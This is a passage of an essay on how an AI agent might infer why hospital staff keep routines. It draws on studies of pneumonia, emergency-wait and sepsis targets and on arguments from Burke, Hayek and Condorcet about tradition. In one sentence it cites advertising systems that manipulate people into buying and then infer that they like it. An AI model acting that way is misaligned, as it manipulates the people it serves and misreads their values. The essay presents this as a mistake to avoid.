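Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would switch if it could have the good effect without the bad one. Alexander liked this test but pointed out that people within a system may disagree. A charity's board, staff and donors might be glad to help the poor just as much without paying the chief executive, but the chief executive would not be. An agent that offered the ward a five-minute check as safe as the meeting could find people similarly divided, particularly if the meeting is part of a bargain between departments.

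### Evidence that separates the explanations

The agent can look at what happens when conditions change, what people defend even to their own disadvantage, and what they say when asked. The table gives the likely responses of the three kinds of staff. Realistically, the self-defeating staff are people who want speed and wrongly think the meeting provides it. These predictions are inferences that assume people respond fairly sensibly to what they know.

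| Event | Staff who value the check | Staff who follow habit | Staff who want speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software starts blocking dangerous combinations of drugs | Shorten the meeting, or turn to risks the software misses | Carry on as before | Carry on, because there are still phone calls to avoid |
| The pharmacy starts charging the ward for its time | Pay | Let the meeting lapse | Pay |
| Someone shows them that the calls would take less time | Defend the meeting anyway | Have no strong view | Want to stop |

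Only the timings distinguish all three, and showing them to people is also by far the easiest test. Willingness to pay doesn't distinguish staff who value the check from staff who have misjudged the time, even though it looks like the most convincing evidence of value.

The agent should be careful about what it infers from changes it causes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that manipulate people into buying something and then conclude that they like it. The agent could make the same mistake if it filled the pharmacist's afternoons with other work, saw the meetings stop, and concluded that nobody had wanted them.

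Looking at how people reach a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a very strong hand against Bob, who is playing as if his is stronger. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will. Her call is the same either way, but knowing whether she relied on the cards or on his confidence helps to tell the two goals apart. On the ward, a pharmacist who looks up each patient's kidney function before the meeting is probably there to check doses. The agent should be wary of labels, though, because somebody may tick a "safety review" box without reviewing anything.

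People's own explanations are imperfect evidence, but it would be odd to ignore them. Alexander notes that President Biden's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, taken alone, fitted many motives, including slowing Chinese AI and keeping Chinese children off video games. Nobody takes the video game motive seriously, because we also know what officials said, who lobbied them and what such people usually worry about.

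Answers depend on how someone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions changed what people said about their own values. An agent that began by mentioning its discharge target would probably hear more about speed than one that began by asking what could go wrong if the meeting stopped. The agent should ask the nurse and the pharmacist that second question separately, before showing either of them the timings. The nurse might say that she values the check, and the pharmacist that the meeting saves her phone calls. If both are sincere, the timings would change the pharmacist's mind but would not affect the nurse's reason for the meeting.

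## What happened when hospitals were held to process targets?

The nurse and the pharmacist can tell the agent what they think would go wrong without their meeting, but they may never have seen the ward run without it. By setting process targets, governments and insurers have, in effect, tested what happens when hospitals drop a routine. A process target is a required level of performance on a step of the work, such as a time limit, rather than on the result. Staff who were doing something slower have to stop, whatever their reason, and researchers can then look for what patients lost or gained.

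Three such targets cover antibiotics for pneumonia, waits in emergency departments and the treatment of sepsis. The researchers who studied them did not ask what an observer could have inferred about hospitals' goals from their earlier practice. The inferences drawn here, and the comparison between the three cases, go beyond what the researchers claimed.

### Antibiotics for pneumonia within four hours

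Someone who arrives at an emergency department coughing and short of breath may have pneumonia, which antibiotics can treat, or heart failure or asthma, which they can't. A doctor who isn't sure may wait for an X-ray before prescribing. From 2004, almost all American hospitals publicly reported the percentage of their pneumonia patients who had received antibiotics within four hours of arrival, which gave doctors a reason to prescribe sooner.

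The evidence for giving pneumonia patients antibiotics quickly came from medical records. In 2004, Peter Houck and colleagues reported on more than 13,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, who hadn't taken antibiotics before they arrived at the hospital. Of those who got antibiotics within four hours, 11.6 percent died within 30 days, compared with 12.7 percent of those who got them later. But the patients weren't randomly assigned to early or late treatment. Doctors recognize typical pneumonia quickly, while patients with confusing symptoms wait longer and may die more often for reasons unrelated to the wait.

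*Evidence behind the 4-hour rule for initiation of antibiotic therapy* (2008) reviews 13 observational studies of early and late antibiotics, whose results differed even in the direction of the effect. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In one methodologically weak study, the odds ratio for death with antibiotics within four hours was 0.24, which would be a very large benefit. Only one study both enrolled patients as they arrived and adjusted for severity with a standard pneumonia score. Its odds ratio was 1.99, so early treatment was associated with about twice the odds of death. The review concludes that the evidence didn't justify giving the four-hour limit so much priority.

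*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) compared 255 adults whom emergency doctors at one hospital diagnosed with pneumonia when the antibiotic time limit was eight hours with 293 diagnosed after it fell to four. The odds that a patient met the standard criteria for pneumonia at admission fell by 39 percent. If half the patients had met the criteria under the old limit, about 38 percent would have met them under the new one. At discharge, the emergency doctor's diagnosis agreed with the criteria in 62.0 percent of the first group and 53.9 percent of the second, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

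The average time to the first dose barely changed, from 167 minutes to 158. Both averages are well under the new four-hour limit, so it can only have mattered for a minority of patients. Welker and colleagues concluded that the limit had failed to speed up treatment. That may be slightly harsh, because the times also varied less (the standard deviation fell from 119 minutes to 96), which suggests that fewer patients waited very long.

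The national evidence is more reassuring. Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder (2009), in *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia*, used survey data on 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms, from before and after public reporting began. Pneumonia diagnoses rose from 10 to 11 percent of visits and antibiotic use from 34 to 35 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals also didn't seem to be giving these patients priority, since their waits to see a doctor lengthened about as much as everyone else's.

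The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Friedberg and colleagues had no data on whether diagnoses were correct. They argue that if accuracy had fallen while the rate of diagnosis stayed the same, doctors must have been missing more real cases, offsetting the false ones. But a very small increase in the rate could also lower accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people arrive with respiratory symptoms, and doctors diagnose pneumonia in 100 of them, 62 correctly. If the time limit leads doctors to diagnose ten more people, all wrongly, the share of correct diagnoses falls to 56 percent. That drop is about two-thirds of the decline that Welker and colleagues found at discharge, yet the rate of diagnosis in the survey would rise only from 10 percent to 11.

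The pressure on hospitals also varied. Friedberg and colleagues cite a study of hospitals that volunteered for a program that tied payments to these scores. The higher-scoring hospitals gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and other conditions that didn't call for them. Public reporting alone may have been too weak an incentive to produce the same effect.

Friedberg and colleagues thought their results didn't support relaxing the rule, but the organizations behind it relaxed it anyway. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures, extended the limit to six hours and stopped counting patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit from its own advice and recommended only that patients get their first dose in the emergency department.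 Medicare later retired the measure. The exception for uncertain diagnoses put in writing what doctors had been protecting all along, the chance to diagnose patients before treating them.

Suppose an agent reading a hospital's records in 2003 had been told to get antibiotics to pneumonia patients sooner. It would have seen that some patients waited much longer than others. A doctor can order antibiotics in a few seconds, so if she had already seen the patient and still held back, she probably had a reason. But the agent might easily have inferred that nobody had noticed or minded the delay.

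The agent would have had trouble finding that reason because hospitals calculated the score using only patients who left with a diagnosis of pneumonia, and those patients usually didn't benefit from waiting. Waiting mainly helped people who turned out to have something else and so avoided a drug they didn't need. Those people weren't in the data, so the agent could have studied every case behind the score and found no sign that waiting protected anyone.

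### England's four-hour limit

Part of the wait for antibiotics had nothing to do with diagnosis and does not seem to have protected anyone. Friedberg and colleagues found that patients with respiratory symptoms waited an average of 38 minutes to see a doctor in the fifth of hospitals with the best antibiotic scores, and 66 minutes in the fifth with the worst. Other patients at the same hospitals had similar waits.

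In 2000, the government announced a limit on emergency department stays in England. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and in 2010 the government lowered the requirement to 95 percent. According to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs, and in 2011–12 a hospital that missed it in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned on average for treating one.

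Some hospitals met the target in ways that didn't help patients. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Some also kept patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident it could deal with them within four hours. Gruber and colleagues quote a medical student who complained that a patient's name on the electronic board "lights up like a Christmas tree" after three hours, and that managers then cared more about the time than the illness.

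The four-hour limit applied to every public hospital in England, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began. Researchers therefore couldn't compare hospitals with and without the limit to find out whether it left patients better or worse off. Gruber and colleagues instead looked for its effects in the records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. A graph of how long patients stayed has a tall spike just before four hours. Data from a large American hospital, which had no such limit, show no spike.

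The researchers grouped the visits by length of stay, in ten-minute intervals. They assumed that the limit didn't affect very short or very long stays, and fitted a smooth curve to the counts for those stays. They then used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval between three hours and six hours and forty minutes without the limit. Hospitals recorded more departures than estimated just before four hours and fewer just after. The surplus and the shortfall should be equal, since they represent the same patients leaving earlier, and the researchers used this to decide where the affected range ended.

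The limit shortened affected patients' stays by an estimated 19 minutes using this method, or 21 minutes in the later published version (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023).

The four-hour limit's effect on treatment is harder to calculate, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. If staff hurry some of them, the group leaving just before four hours will include more admissions even if every patient gets the same treatment as before. Suppose 100 patients would have left in the last ten minutes before the limit anyway, 30 of them admitted to the hospital. Staff hurry another 100 who would have left later, 40 of whom would have been admitted anyway. We would then expect 70 admissions among the 200. If the hospital records 90, the limit has caused the other 20. Gruber and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for tests, costs and deaths.

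Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The extra patients got little treatment after admission, so hospitals seem to have admitted them mainly to meet the target. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 percent. But deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent among the affected patients, and after a year there were still about 3 percent fewer deaths than expected.

A 14 percent fall in deaths is a surprisingly large effect for about 20 minutes, and the estimate depends on the assumption that the patients staff hurried were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours. If staff had picked healthier ones, the group leaving just before the limit would have had fewer deaths than predicted, even if hurrying had saved nobody. Gruber and colleagues checked for this using characteristics such as age and found no sign of it, but they couldn't check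 anything a doctor saw at the bedside and didn't record.

False recording may also have contributed to the spike, but Gruber and colleagues doubt that it explains much, because 23 percent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. If staff had been freely inventing departure times, those hospitals could have invented a few more and avoided the fines. Admissions and deaths also changed at the four-hour mark, and falsifying a departure time would not prevent a death.

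Deaths could have fallen because patients waited less or because more of them were admitted. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared patients who differed in severity and patients who arrived when the wards were more or less crowded. The limit's effect on waits varied with severity, but its effect on admissions was much the same for all patients. When they compared levels of crowding, the effect on admissions varied and the effect on waits was much the same. The fall in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, which suggests that shorter waits saved the lives. The crowding result seems more convincing than the severity result, because very few mildly ill patients die whatever a hospital does, so almost any improvement would save more lives among the severely ill.

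The study estimates what would happen if the government removed the limit and hospitals kept the staff and software they had added to meet it. It therefore doesn't measure the full effect of introducing the limit in 2004, which could have been larger or smaller.

The limit still exists, but hospitals now routinely miss it. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (September 2026), the official standard is still 95 percent, which the National Health Service last met in 2013–14. Performance fell to 70.8 percent in 2022–23 and rose to 74.9 percent in 2025–26. The interim goal is 85 percent by 2028–29. Church (2026), in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, reports that more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in English emergency departments in October 2026.

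The audit office's press release, *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, cites an official analysis in which people who waited 12 hours or more were twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who waited two hours. This comparison probably overstates the harm of waiting, because patients who need a hospital bed are sicker and also stay longer in the emergency department.

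A nurse quoted by Gruber and colleagues remembered people spending 12 hours on trolleys in an English emergency department before the limit. Everyone who worked there knew about it. An agent studying the department then could have inferred that the hospital considered such waits acceptable, on the argument that people who know the results of what they do and carry on have tacitly accepted them. It might even have supposed that the waits served a purpose, such as allowing time to observe patients.

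But no doctor or nurse could have ended the waits alone, since seeing one patient sooner meant seeing another later. Shortening the queue for everyone took more staff, new software and pressure on the wards to free up beds, and the people who could arrange those things weren't the ones watching patients wait on trolleys. When a practice is very hard to end, as a truce is, its persistence is poor evidence that anybody values it. The fall in deaths under the limit suggests that the waits were doing harm that nobody at the hospital wanted.

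The health service has missed its four-hour target for twelve years, but in that time it has spent heavily on emergency care. This includes £1.6 billion over two years to reduce delays in discharging patients from wards, because those delays keep emergency patients waiting for beds. An agent that looked only at the missed targets might wrongly conclude that the service no longer cares about four hours. The audit office cites arranging take-home medicines as one cause of discharge delays. The invented hospital's instruction to speed up discharge therefore has a serious purpose, and managers under this pressure would question a step like taking fifteen minutes to go over a patient's drugs.

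Even the emergency waits were partly useful. The extra admissions suggest that, without the four-hour limit, doctors would have used some of the additional time to establish that a patient could safely go home. When they ran out of time, they admitted the patient instead. An agent that treated the whole wait as waste would have missed this. An agent that arrived after 2004 could also have made the opposite mistake and inferred from the spike that doctors had a medical reason for finishing with patients at three hours and fifty minutes.

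### The sepsis bundle

The third target, SEP-1, is a set of steps that American hospitals must complete for patients with sepsis. Within three hours, staff must measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen), take blood cultures and give antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate must also get 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram person. If the first lactate level was high, staff must repeat the test within six hours. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form, may also need drugs to raise their blood pressure, and a clinician must examine them again and document the examination.

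A hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every required step. If staff complete each step 95 percent of the time, they will complete every step for about 77 percent of patients who need five steps and about 70 percent of those who need seven. The sickest patients need the most steps, so they are more likely to count as failures even if staff are equally careful with everyone.

This makes it hard to tell whether the bundle works. Nursing Network repeats a common argument for it, that compliance lowered deaths from 27 percent to 22 percent. An invented example shows the problem with such comparisons. Suppose a hospital treats 100 simple cases, of whom 5 percent die, and 100 complicated ones, of whom 25 percent die, and the bundle does not change the death rate in either group. Staff complete it for 80 of the simple cases and 40 of the complicated ones.

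| Patients | Bundle completed | Deaths | Bundle not completed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 80 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Complicated cases | 40 | 10 | 60 | 15 |
| All | 120 | 14 (12 percent) | 80 | 16 (20 percent) |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would think that the bundle saved lives.

Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, tested for this problem by having clinicians read the medical records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Staff had completed the bundle for 335 patients (57 percent), of whom 11.9 percent died in the hospital, compared with 16.1 percent of the others. The researchers then calculated the odds ratio for death with compliant care, adjusting for more patient characteristics at each stage.

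| What the comparison allows for | Odds ratio for death | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No facts about the patient | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| Background and other illnesses | 0.71 | 0.42 to 1.18 |
| Also the source of the infection | 0.71 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Also severity, from vital signs and laboratory tests | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.49 |
| Also complexity, mostly from reading the records | 1.08 | 0.61 to 1.91 |

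The apparent benefit disappeared by the last row. (The raw death rates give an odds ratio of about 0.71, so the 0.60 in the first row probably reflects an adjustment for differences between the four hospitals.)

The last row helps explain why staff departed from the rule. Patients without compliant care were more often confused, delirious or intoxicated, which makes diagnosis hard, and they less often reported fever or chills. Among them, 22 percent needed a bedside procedure, such as a breathing tube, compared with 12 percent of the others. For 33 percent, compared with 21 percent, the main cause of illness turned out not to be a bacterial infection. A doctor who is putting in a breathing tube or treating a failing heart has a good reason to be late with a second lactate test.

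Hospital databases have fields for age, blood pressure and laboratory results, but usually not for how strongly a doctor suspected an infection or how many attempts it took to get a needle into a vein. Earlier studies that relied on such fields could therefore adjust for little more than the first four rows of the table. The clinicians were acting on information that the data omitted, a problem the previous section described, but here a careful reader could recover much of it from the written notes. An agent that can read those notes has less excuse than the earlier researchers for assuming that clinicians had no reason for a decision just because the database has no field for it.

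These results don't show that the bundle is useless, because the last confidence interval, 0.61 to 1.91, is compatible with a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. For the 214 patients in septic shock, the estimate only rose from 0.52 to 0.53 after all the adjustments, although the group was too small for a firm conclusion. Rhee and colleagues consider their findings most relevant to patients who aren't in shock.

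The steps also differ in importance. Rhee and colleagues report that earlier research consistently found prompt antibiotics to be the most valuable part of the bundle, especially for patients in shock. But late antibiotics were the recorded reason for only 16.5 percent of failures, compared with 31 percent for too little fluid and about 20 percent for a missing second lactate test. A hospital could therefore raise its score considerably without giving anyone antibiotics sooner.

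Several other studies followed hospitals over time instead of comparing compliant with noncompliant patients. According to Rhee and colleagues, these studies collectively found that after Medicare introduced SEP-1 in 2015, hospitals gave more broad-spectrum antibiotics and fluid and measured lactate more often, but sepsis deaths didn't fall as a result. This is probably better evidence about the target itself, since it doesn't depend on which patients got compliant care.

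Medicare nevertheless now adjusts hospitals' payments based on their SEP-1 compliance, which they originally only had to report. The Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year 2026 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Quick Reference Guide* (2023) covers the first year of this change, when compliance during 2024 affected payments from October 2025. A hospital needed to comply for at least 59.7 percent of patients to reach the achievement threshold, and the benchmark was 84.4 percent. National compliance was about 60 percent in 2023, so a typical hospital was close to the threshold.

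The arrangement continues in the current fiscal year, which began in October 2026. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from an association of hospital finance staff, reports that Medicare holds back 2 percent of hospitals' base payments, about $1.9 billion in total, and returns the money according to their scores. SEP-1 is one of six safety measures in the score and is listed through fiscal 2032.

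Hospitals and doctors objected to this change. According to the health writer Dorothy Brooks, the American Hospital Association warned Medicare in 2023 that paying for compliance with a flawed measure could have too many unintended consequences. Several medical societies would prefer to judge hospitals on outcomes, adjusted for how sick patients were, which would leave doctors freer to adapt treatment to complicated cases. Medicare is moving a little in that direction. HFMA reports that from fiscal 2030, hospitals may also lose money if too many sepsis patients return within 30 days, after adjustment for age, frailty and other illnesses.

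An agent assigned to improve a hospital's sepsis care could easily misread departures from SEP-1 as a reason to make the required steps automatic. The database would show that staff skipped steps for 43 percent of patients and that those patients died more often. But automation would disproportionately change the care of patients with a second serious illness or an unclear diagnosis, and for some of them the staff's judgement was probably better than the rule. The agent also shouldn't defer to every departure, since some patients surely got late antibiotics because the department was busy or somebody forgot. For each step, it would need to read the notes of the patients for whom staff skipped it.

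### Whether a delay follows the patient or the crowd

Timestamps alone don't show whether a patient was waiting for a diagnosis, which protected them from the wrong treatment, or for a free doctor, which mostly harmed them. Before anyone set a target, the agent could have begun to tell these waits apart by looking at what made them longer.

Gruber and colleagues found that patients of every severity waited longer at busy times than at quiet ones, as we would expect of a queue. A doctor who can't tell pneumonia from heart failure has to wait for the X-ray on a quiet night too, but doesn't have to when the diagnosis is obvious. Departures from SEP-1 also varied with the patient's condition. Suppose an agent finds these average times to treatment in an invented emergency department:

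| | Clear diagnosis | Unclear diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 40 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Busy evening | 120 minutes | 180 minutes |

Crowding adds 80 minutes for both groups, and an unclear diagnosis adds 60 whether or not the department is busy. The agent could reasonably try to reduce the crowding delay first, by finding more evening staff or freeing beds sooner, and ask the doctors how they use the other 60 minutes before trying to cut them.

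This comparison can help the agent decide what to ask about, but it can't establish that a delay is useful. The extra 60 minutes might come from a slow laboratory. A delay can also depend on who the patient is for a bad reason, as the panel's gradings at St George's depended on who the applicant was. If patients with foreign surnames waited longer on both quiet nights and busy evenings, the agent would have a problem to report to the hospital and no reason to preserve the delay.

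For the discharge meeting, the agent could check whether meetings run long for patients who take many drugs or on afternoons when the pharmacist has several wards to visit. But the hospital's discharge times have the same gap as the old pneumonia scores. They only cover the period before the patient leaves, so they can't show whether a patient came back three days later with a drug reaction. The agent would also need readmission records, including those of patients whose meetings the ward had skipped or cut short.

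## Are old practices more likely to be good ones?

The discharge meeting has lasted for years, and many people would count that in its favour before the agent had opened any readmission records. Its age adds little evidence that the staff want it, but it may have lasted because it works. Whether the staff want the meeting and whether it helps are separate questions, since a ward could be attached to a meeting that achieves nothing, or depend on one that nobody thinks they would miss.

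### Experience that nobody can put into words

The politician Edmund Burke made the classic case for inherited practices in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), an attack on reformers who were rebuilding France's institutions from first principles. He thought each person's "private stock of reason" was small, and that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". Two American law professors discuss this passage because some judges rely on tradition when a constitution is unclear. Vermeule (2007), in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, is the more critical. Sunstein (2008), in *Due Process Traditionalism*, also quotes Burke's view that governing takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime.

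If one in 5,000 discharges leads to serious harm from a prescription, a nurse who handles four discharges a shift will send such a patient home about once every six years, and may never hear what happened. A practice that many nurses have adjusted over thirty years could reflect more of these cases than any one of them remembers.

Burke's argument relies on many people having judged a practice acceptable. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that good practices could spread even if nobody had judged them. In a 1983 lecture that Sunstein quotes, he argued that rules about property and promises spread because groups that followed them grew faster than other groups, whether or not anyone understood why. In his view, people therefore depend on "practices which they cannot rationally justify". If Hayek is right, the ward manager's failure to explain the meeting does not count against it. He allowed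 for reform, but wanted reformers to make existing rules produce the same effects more consistently, without replacing the whole system.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a well-known example in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the solids. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate poisoning, so a cook could skip most of this work and her family would seem well. The remaining cyanide would harm them over years, and she would be unlikely to connect their illness with her shortcut. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the early 1600s but not the Amazonian methods of preparing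 it, and Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in Africa.

An agent told to shorten cooking times would have seen the two-day wait in preparing manioc as an obvious thing to cut. It could have asked every cook in the village why they waited and heard only that this was how people prepared it.

### A wheel that improved without an explanation

Nobody recorded how the manioc method in Henrich's example developed, but in an experiment published in 2019, researchers watched a much simpler technique develop among French university students. The students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight on each of its four spokes towards the centre or the rim. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their scores to the next student. The researchers ran 14 chains of five students and paid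 each student partly for the next one's results.

The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the centre and whether the wheel is balanced. After their attempts, the students took a ten-question test on these effects, predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

Between the first and fifth students in a chain, the average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the students had made roughly 70 percent of the possible improvement. The average test score was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the last, so the last students understood the wheel no better than the first, even though it had improved.

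In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. But most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and they narrowed what the next student tried. A student who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the centre mostly built balanced wheels, and so learned little about the effects of imbalance. If someone tells a new nurse that the meeting is for going over the medicines, she may similarly miss anything else it does.

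The experiment supports Hayek's basic claim, though intuition partly guided the students. Olivier Morin, a researcher who wasn't involved, points out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding isn't the same as none. The students avoided adjustments that would obviously have slowed the wheel.

They also got a score after every attempt, so they could easily keep improvements and drop mistakes. A ward gets similar feedback about how long a discharge takes, but very little about whether the patient later has a drug reaction. Trial and error has therefore probably made old discharge routines fairly quick and convenient. It is less likely to have made them safe against rare harms, unless the ward learns what happens to patients after they leave.

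### Counting the judgements behind a practice

Vermeule and Sunstein both use Condorcet's jury theorem to test Burke's argument. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each member of a group judges independently and is more likely than not to get it right. The chance that the majority is right then approaches certainty as the group grows. On this reading, everyone who has kept a tradition going has voted for it.

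Take eleven people, each with a 60 percent chance of correctly judging whether a meeting is worth holding. The majority is right if at least six of them are, so

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The answer is about 75 percent, which is considerably better than any one of them. But the result is sensitive to how they reached their opinions.

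| How the eleven people decide | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60 percent of the time | 75 percent |
| Four copy the first person, the rest decide independently | 62 percent |
| Five copy the first person, the rest decide independently | 60 percent |
| All ten copy the first person | 60 percent |
| Independently, each right 40 percent of the time | 25 percent |

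Five copiers reduce the majority's accuracy as much as ten do, because they and the person they copy already make up a majority. An observer who knew who had copied whom could do better by counting each copied opinion only once. In the second row, that would leave seven independent opinions, whose majority is right 71 percent of the time.

People can have good reasons for copying. Suppose hospitals decide one after another whether to hold discharge meetings. Each can see what earlier hospitals decided and has its own evidence, which points the right way 60 percent of the time. If the first two both adopt the meeting, the third should adopt it even if its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later hospital is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two decide as if they were the first. The chance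 that the first pair to agree is right is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 percent. It stays at 69 percent however many hospitals follow, whereas the majority of 101 hospitals that decided independently would be right about 98 percent of the time.

People who follow a tradition because they trust the wisdom of those before them add no wisdom of their own. Economists call this an informational cascade, and Vermeule uses it to describe what he calls the Burkean paradox. Each person may be acting sensibly, but the more people take Burke's advice to follow tradition, the less informative the tradition becomes. In *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory*, Vermeule (2009) identifies a related problem, that people in larger groups may make less effort to inform themselves because they can rely on others.

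Vermeule stresses that people can discuss a practice and still be independent in the relevant sense, as long as they make up their own minds afterwards. He also mentions research suggesting that overconfident people are useful to a group, because they act on their own information when others would follow the crowd. A new nurse who says in her first week that the meeting is a waste of time may be wrong, but she could prompt her colleagues to look at evidence they had been ignoring.

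Sunstein considers the objection that cascades are too fragile to explain traditions that last for generations. If people buy a useless cold remedy only because others do, they stop once they find that it doesn't work. He answers that people may not get a clear signal that a practice is bad, and those who do may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Vermeule thinks cascades among courts are particularly durable, because courts wait for someone to bring a case, and people don't sue when every earlier court has agreed. Most wards are probably similar. Nobody has the job of reconsidering the discharge meeting, and a nurse who questioned it would start a dispute with the pharmacy.

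The last row of the table shows the effect of shared bias. When people are more likely to be wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Condorcet blamed such errors on prejudice, which Sunstein finds ironic because Burke had praised prejudice as a source of wisdom. The admissions panel at St George's is an example of many people's judgements adding up to a bad practice.

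Even very competent people can make poor decisions as a group if they tend to be wrong at the same time. Vermeule cites an example from the political scientist Krishna Ladha in which adding two poor judges to three good ones makes the group infallible. Three experts might each be right 80 percent of the time but always err in pairs, so their majority is wrong 30 percent of the time. Two other people are right only 30 percent of the time, but in exactly those cases, so they and the one correct expert outvote the other two experts. In the remaining cases, all three experts are right and outvote the pair. The errors of real groups won't offset each other so exactly. But if doctors who trained together all approve of a routine, their agreement may give the agent less evidence than agreement between a doctor, a porter and a patient.

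### Changed conditions and weak selection

Votes can be added up only if people were answering the same question. Sunstein imagines that in 2050 the United States limits families to three children, after a long tradition of letting couples have as many as they like. The tradition supports that freedom under the conditions in which people had it, but may have little bearing on a country that has become badly overcrowded. Similarly, staff who kept the discharge meeting when the ward used paper charts were judging it against the alternatives they had then. Their opinion still has some value, as Vermeule says of old court decisions, but the agent can't simply add it to the opinions of staff who use prescribing software.

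Vermeule also revives an argument from Blaise Pascal and Jeremy Bentham that earlier generations had less history to learn from than we do, even though we tend to think of them as older and wiser. On the ward, today's staff can know what happened after the meeting began, if somebody kept the records.

Hayek's argument depends on some process that removes bad practices, not on votes. Sunstein asks defenders of tradition to say what that process is and what it selects for. Groups that grow faster may have rules that are good for growth but not necessarily for their members. Hospitals usually close because they run out of money, and one extra meeting rarely causes that. Since closure removes all of a hospital's routines at once, useless ones can survive for decades in a hospital that is otherwise well run.

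Even in a competitive industry, selection can be weak. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013; preliminary version 2010), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues studied 17 large Indian textile firms that wove cotton fabric near Mumbai and had typically been in business for twenty years. They gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months at the chosen plants only, helping managers introduce quality checks, regular maintenance and better stock control.

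In the published results, the new practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, and the firms that adopted them opened more plants within three years. The old practices had therefore survived for years despite being clearly worse. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main reason was lack of information. Competition hadn't closed the badly managed firms because the better ones couldn't expand easily. The owners trusted only relatives to run a factory because they feared outside managers would steal. In the draft, the number of male family members was by far the best predictor of a firm's size. The best-managed firm had a single plant because its founder had no brothers or sons.

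When Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years later for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), they found that the plants had dropped about half of the practices adopted during the experiment but still had a large lead over the comparison plants. Two of the most common explanations for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that directors lacked time. So good practices can disappear because one person leaves, just as poor ones can last because nobody knows of an alternative. An agent that finds an abandoned checklist in the hospital's files shouldn't assume that the staff tried it and found it useless.

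### What trials of established practices found

Medicine has the best record of testing practices already in use. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40 percent), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, which the researchers call a reversal. Another 138 (38 percent) reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

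Later reviews found lower rates of reversal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers leading cancer journals.

| Review | Period | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
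| Prasad and colleagues, one journal | 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40 percent |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals | 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24 percent |
| Cancer journals | 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13 percent |

The shares differ partly because the reviews covered different fields and kinds of study. Herrera-Perez and colleagues included only randomized trials and removed 19 apparent reversals that later reviews of the evidence contradicted.

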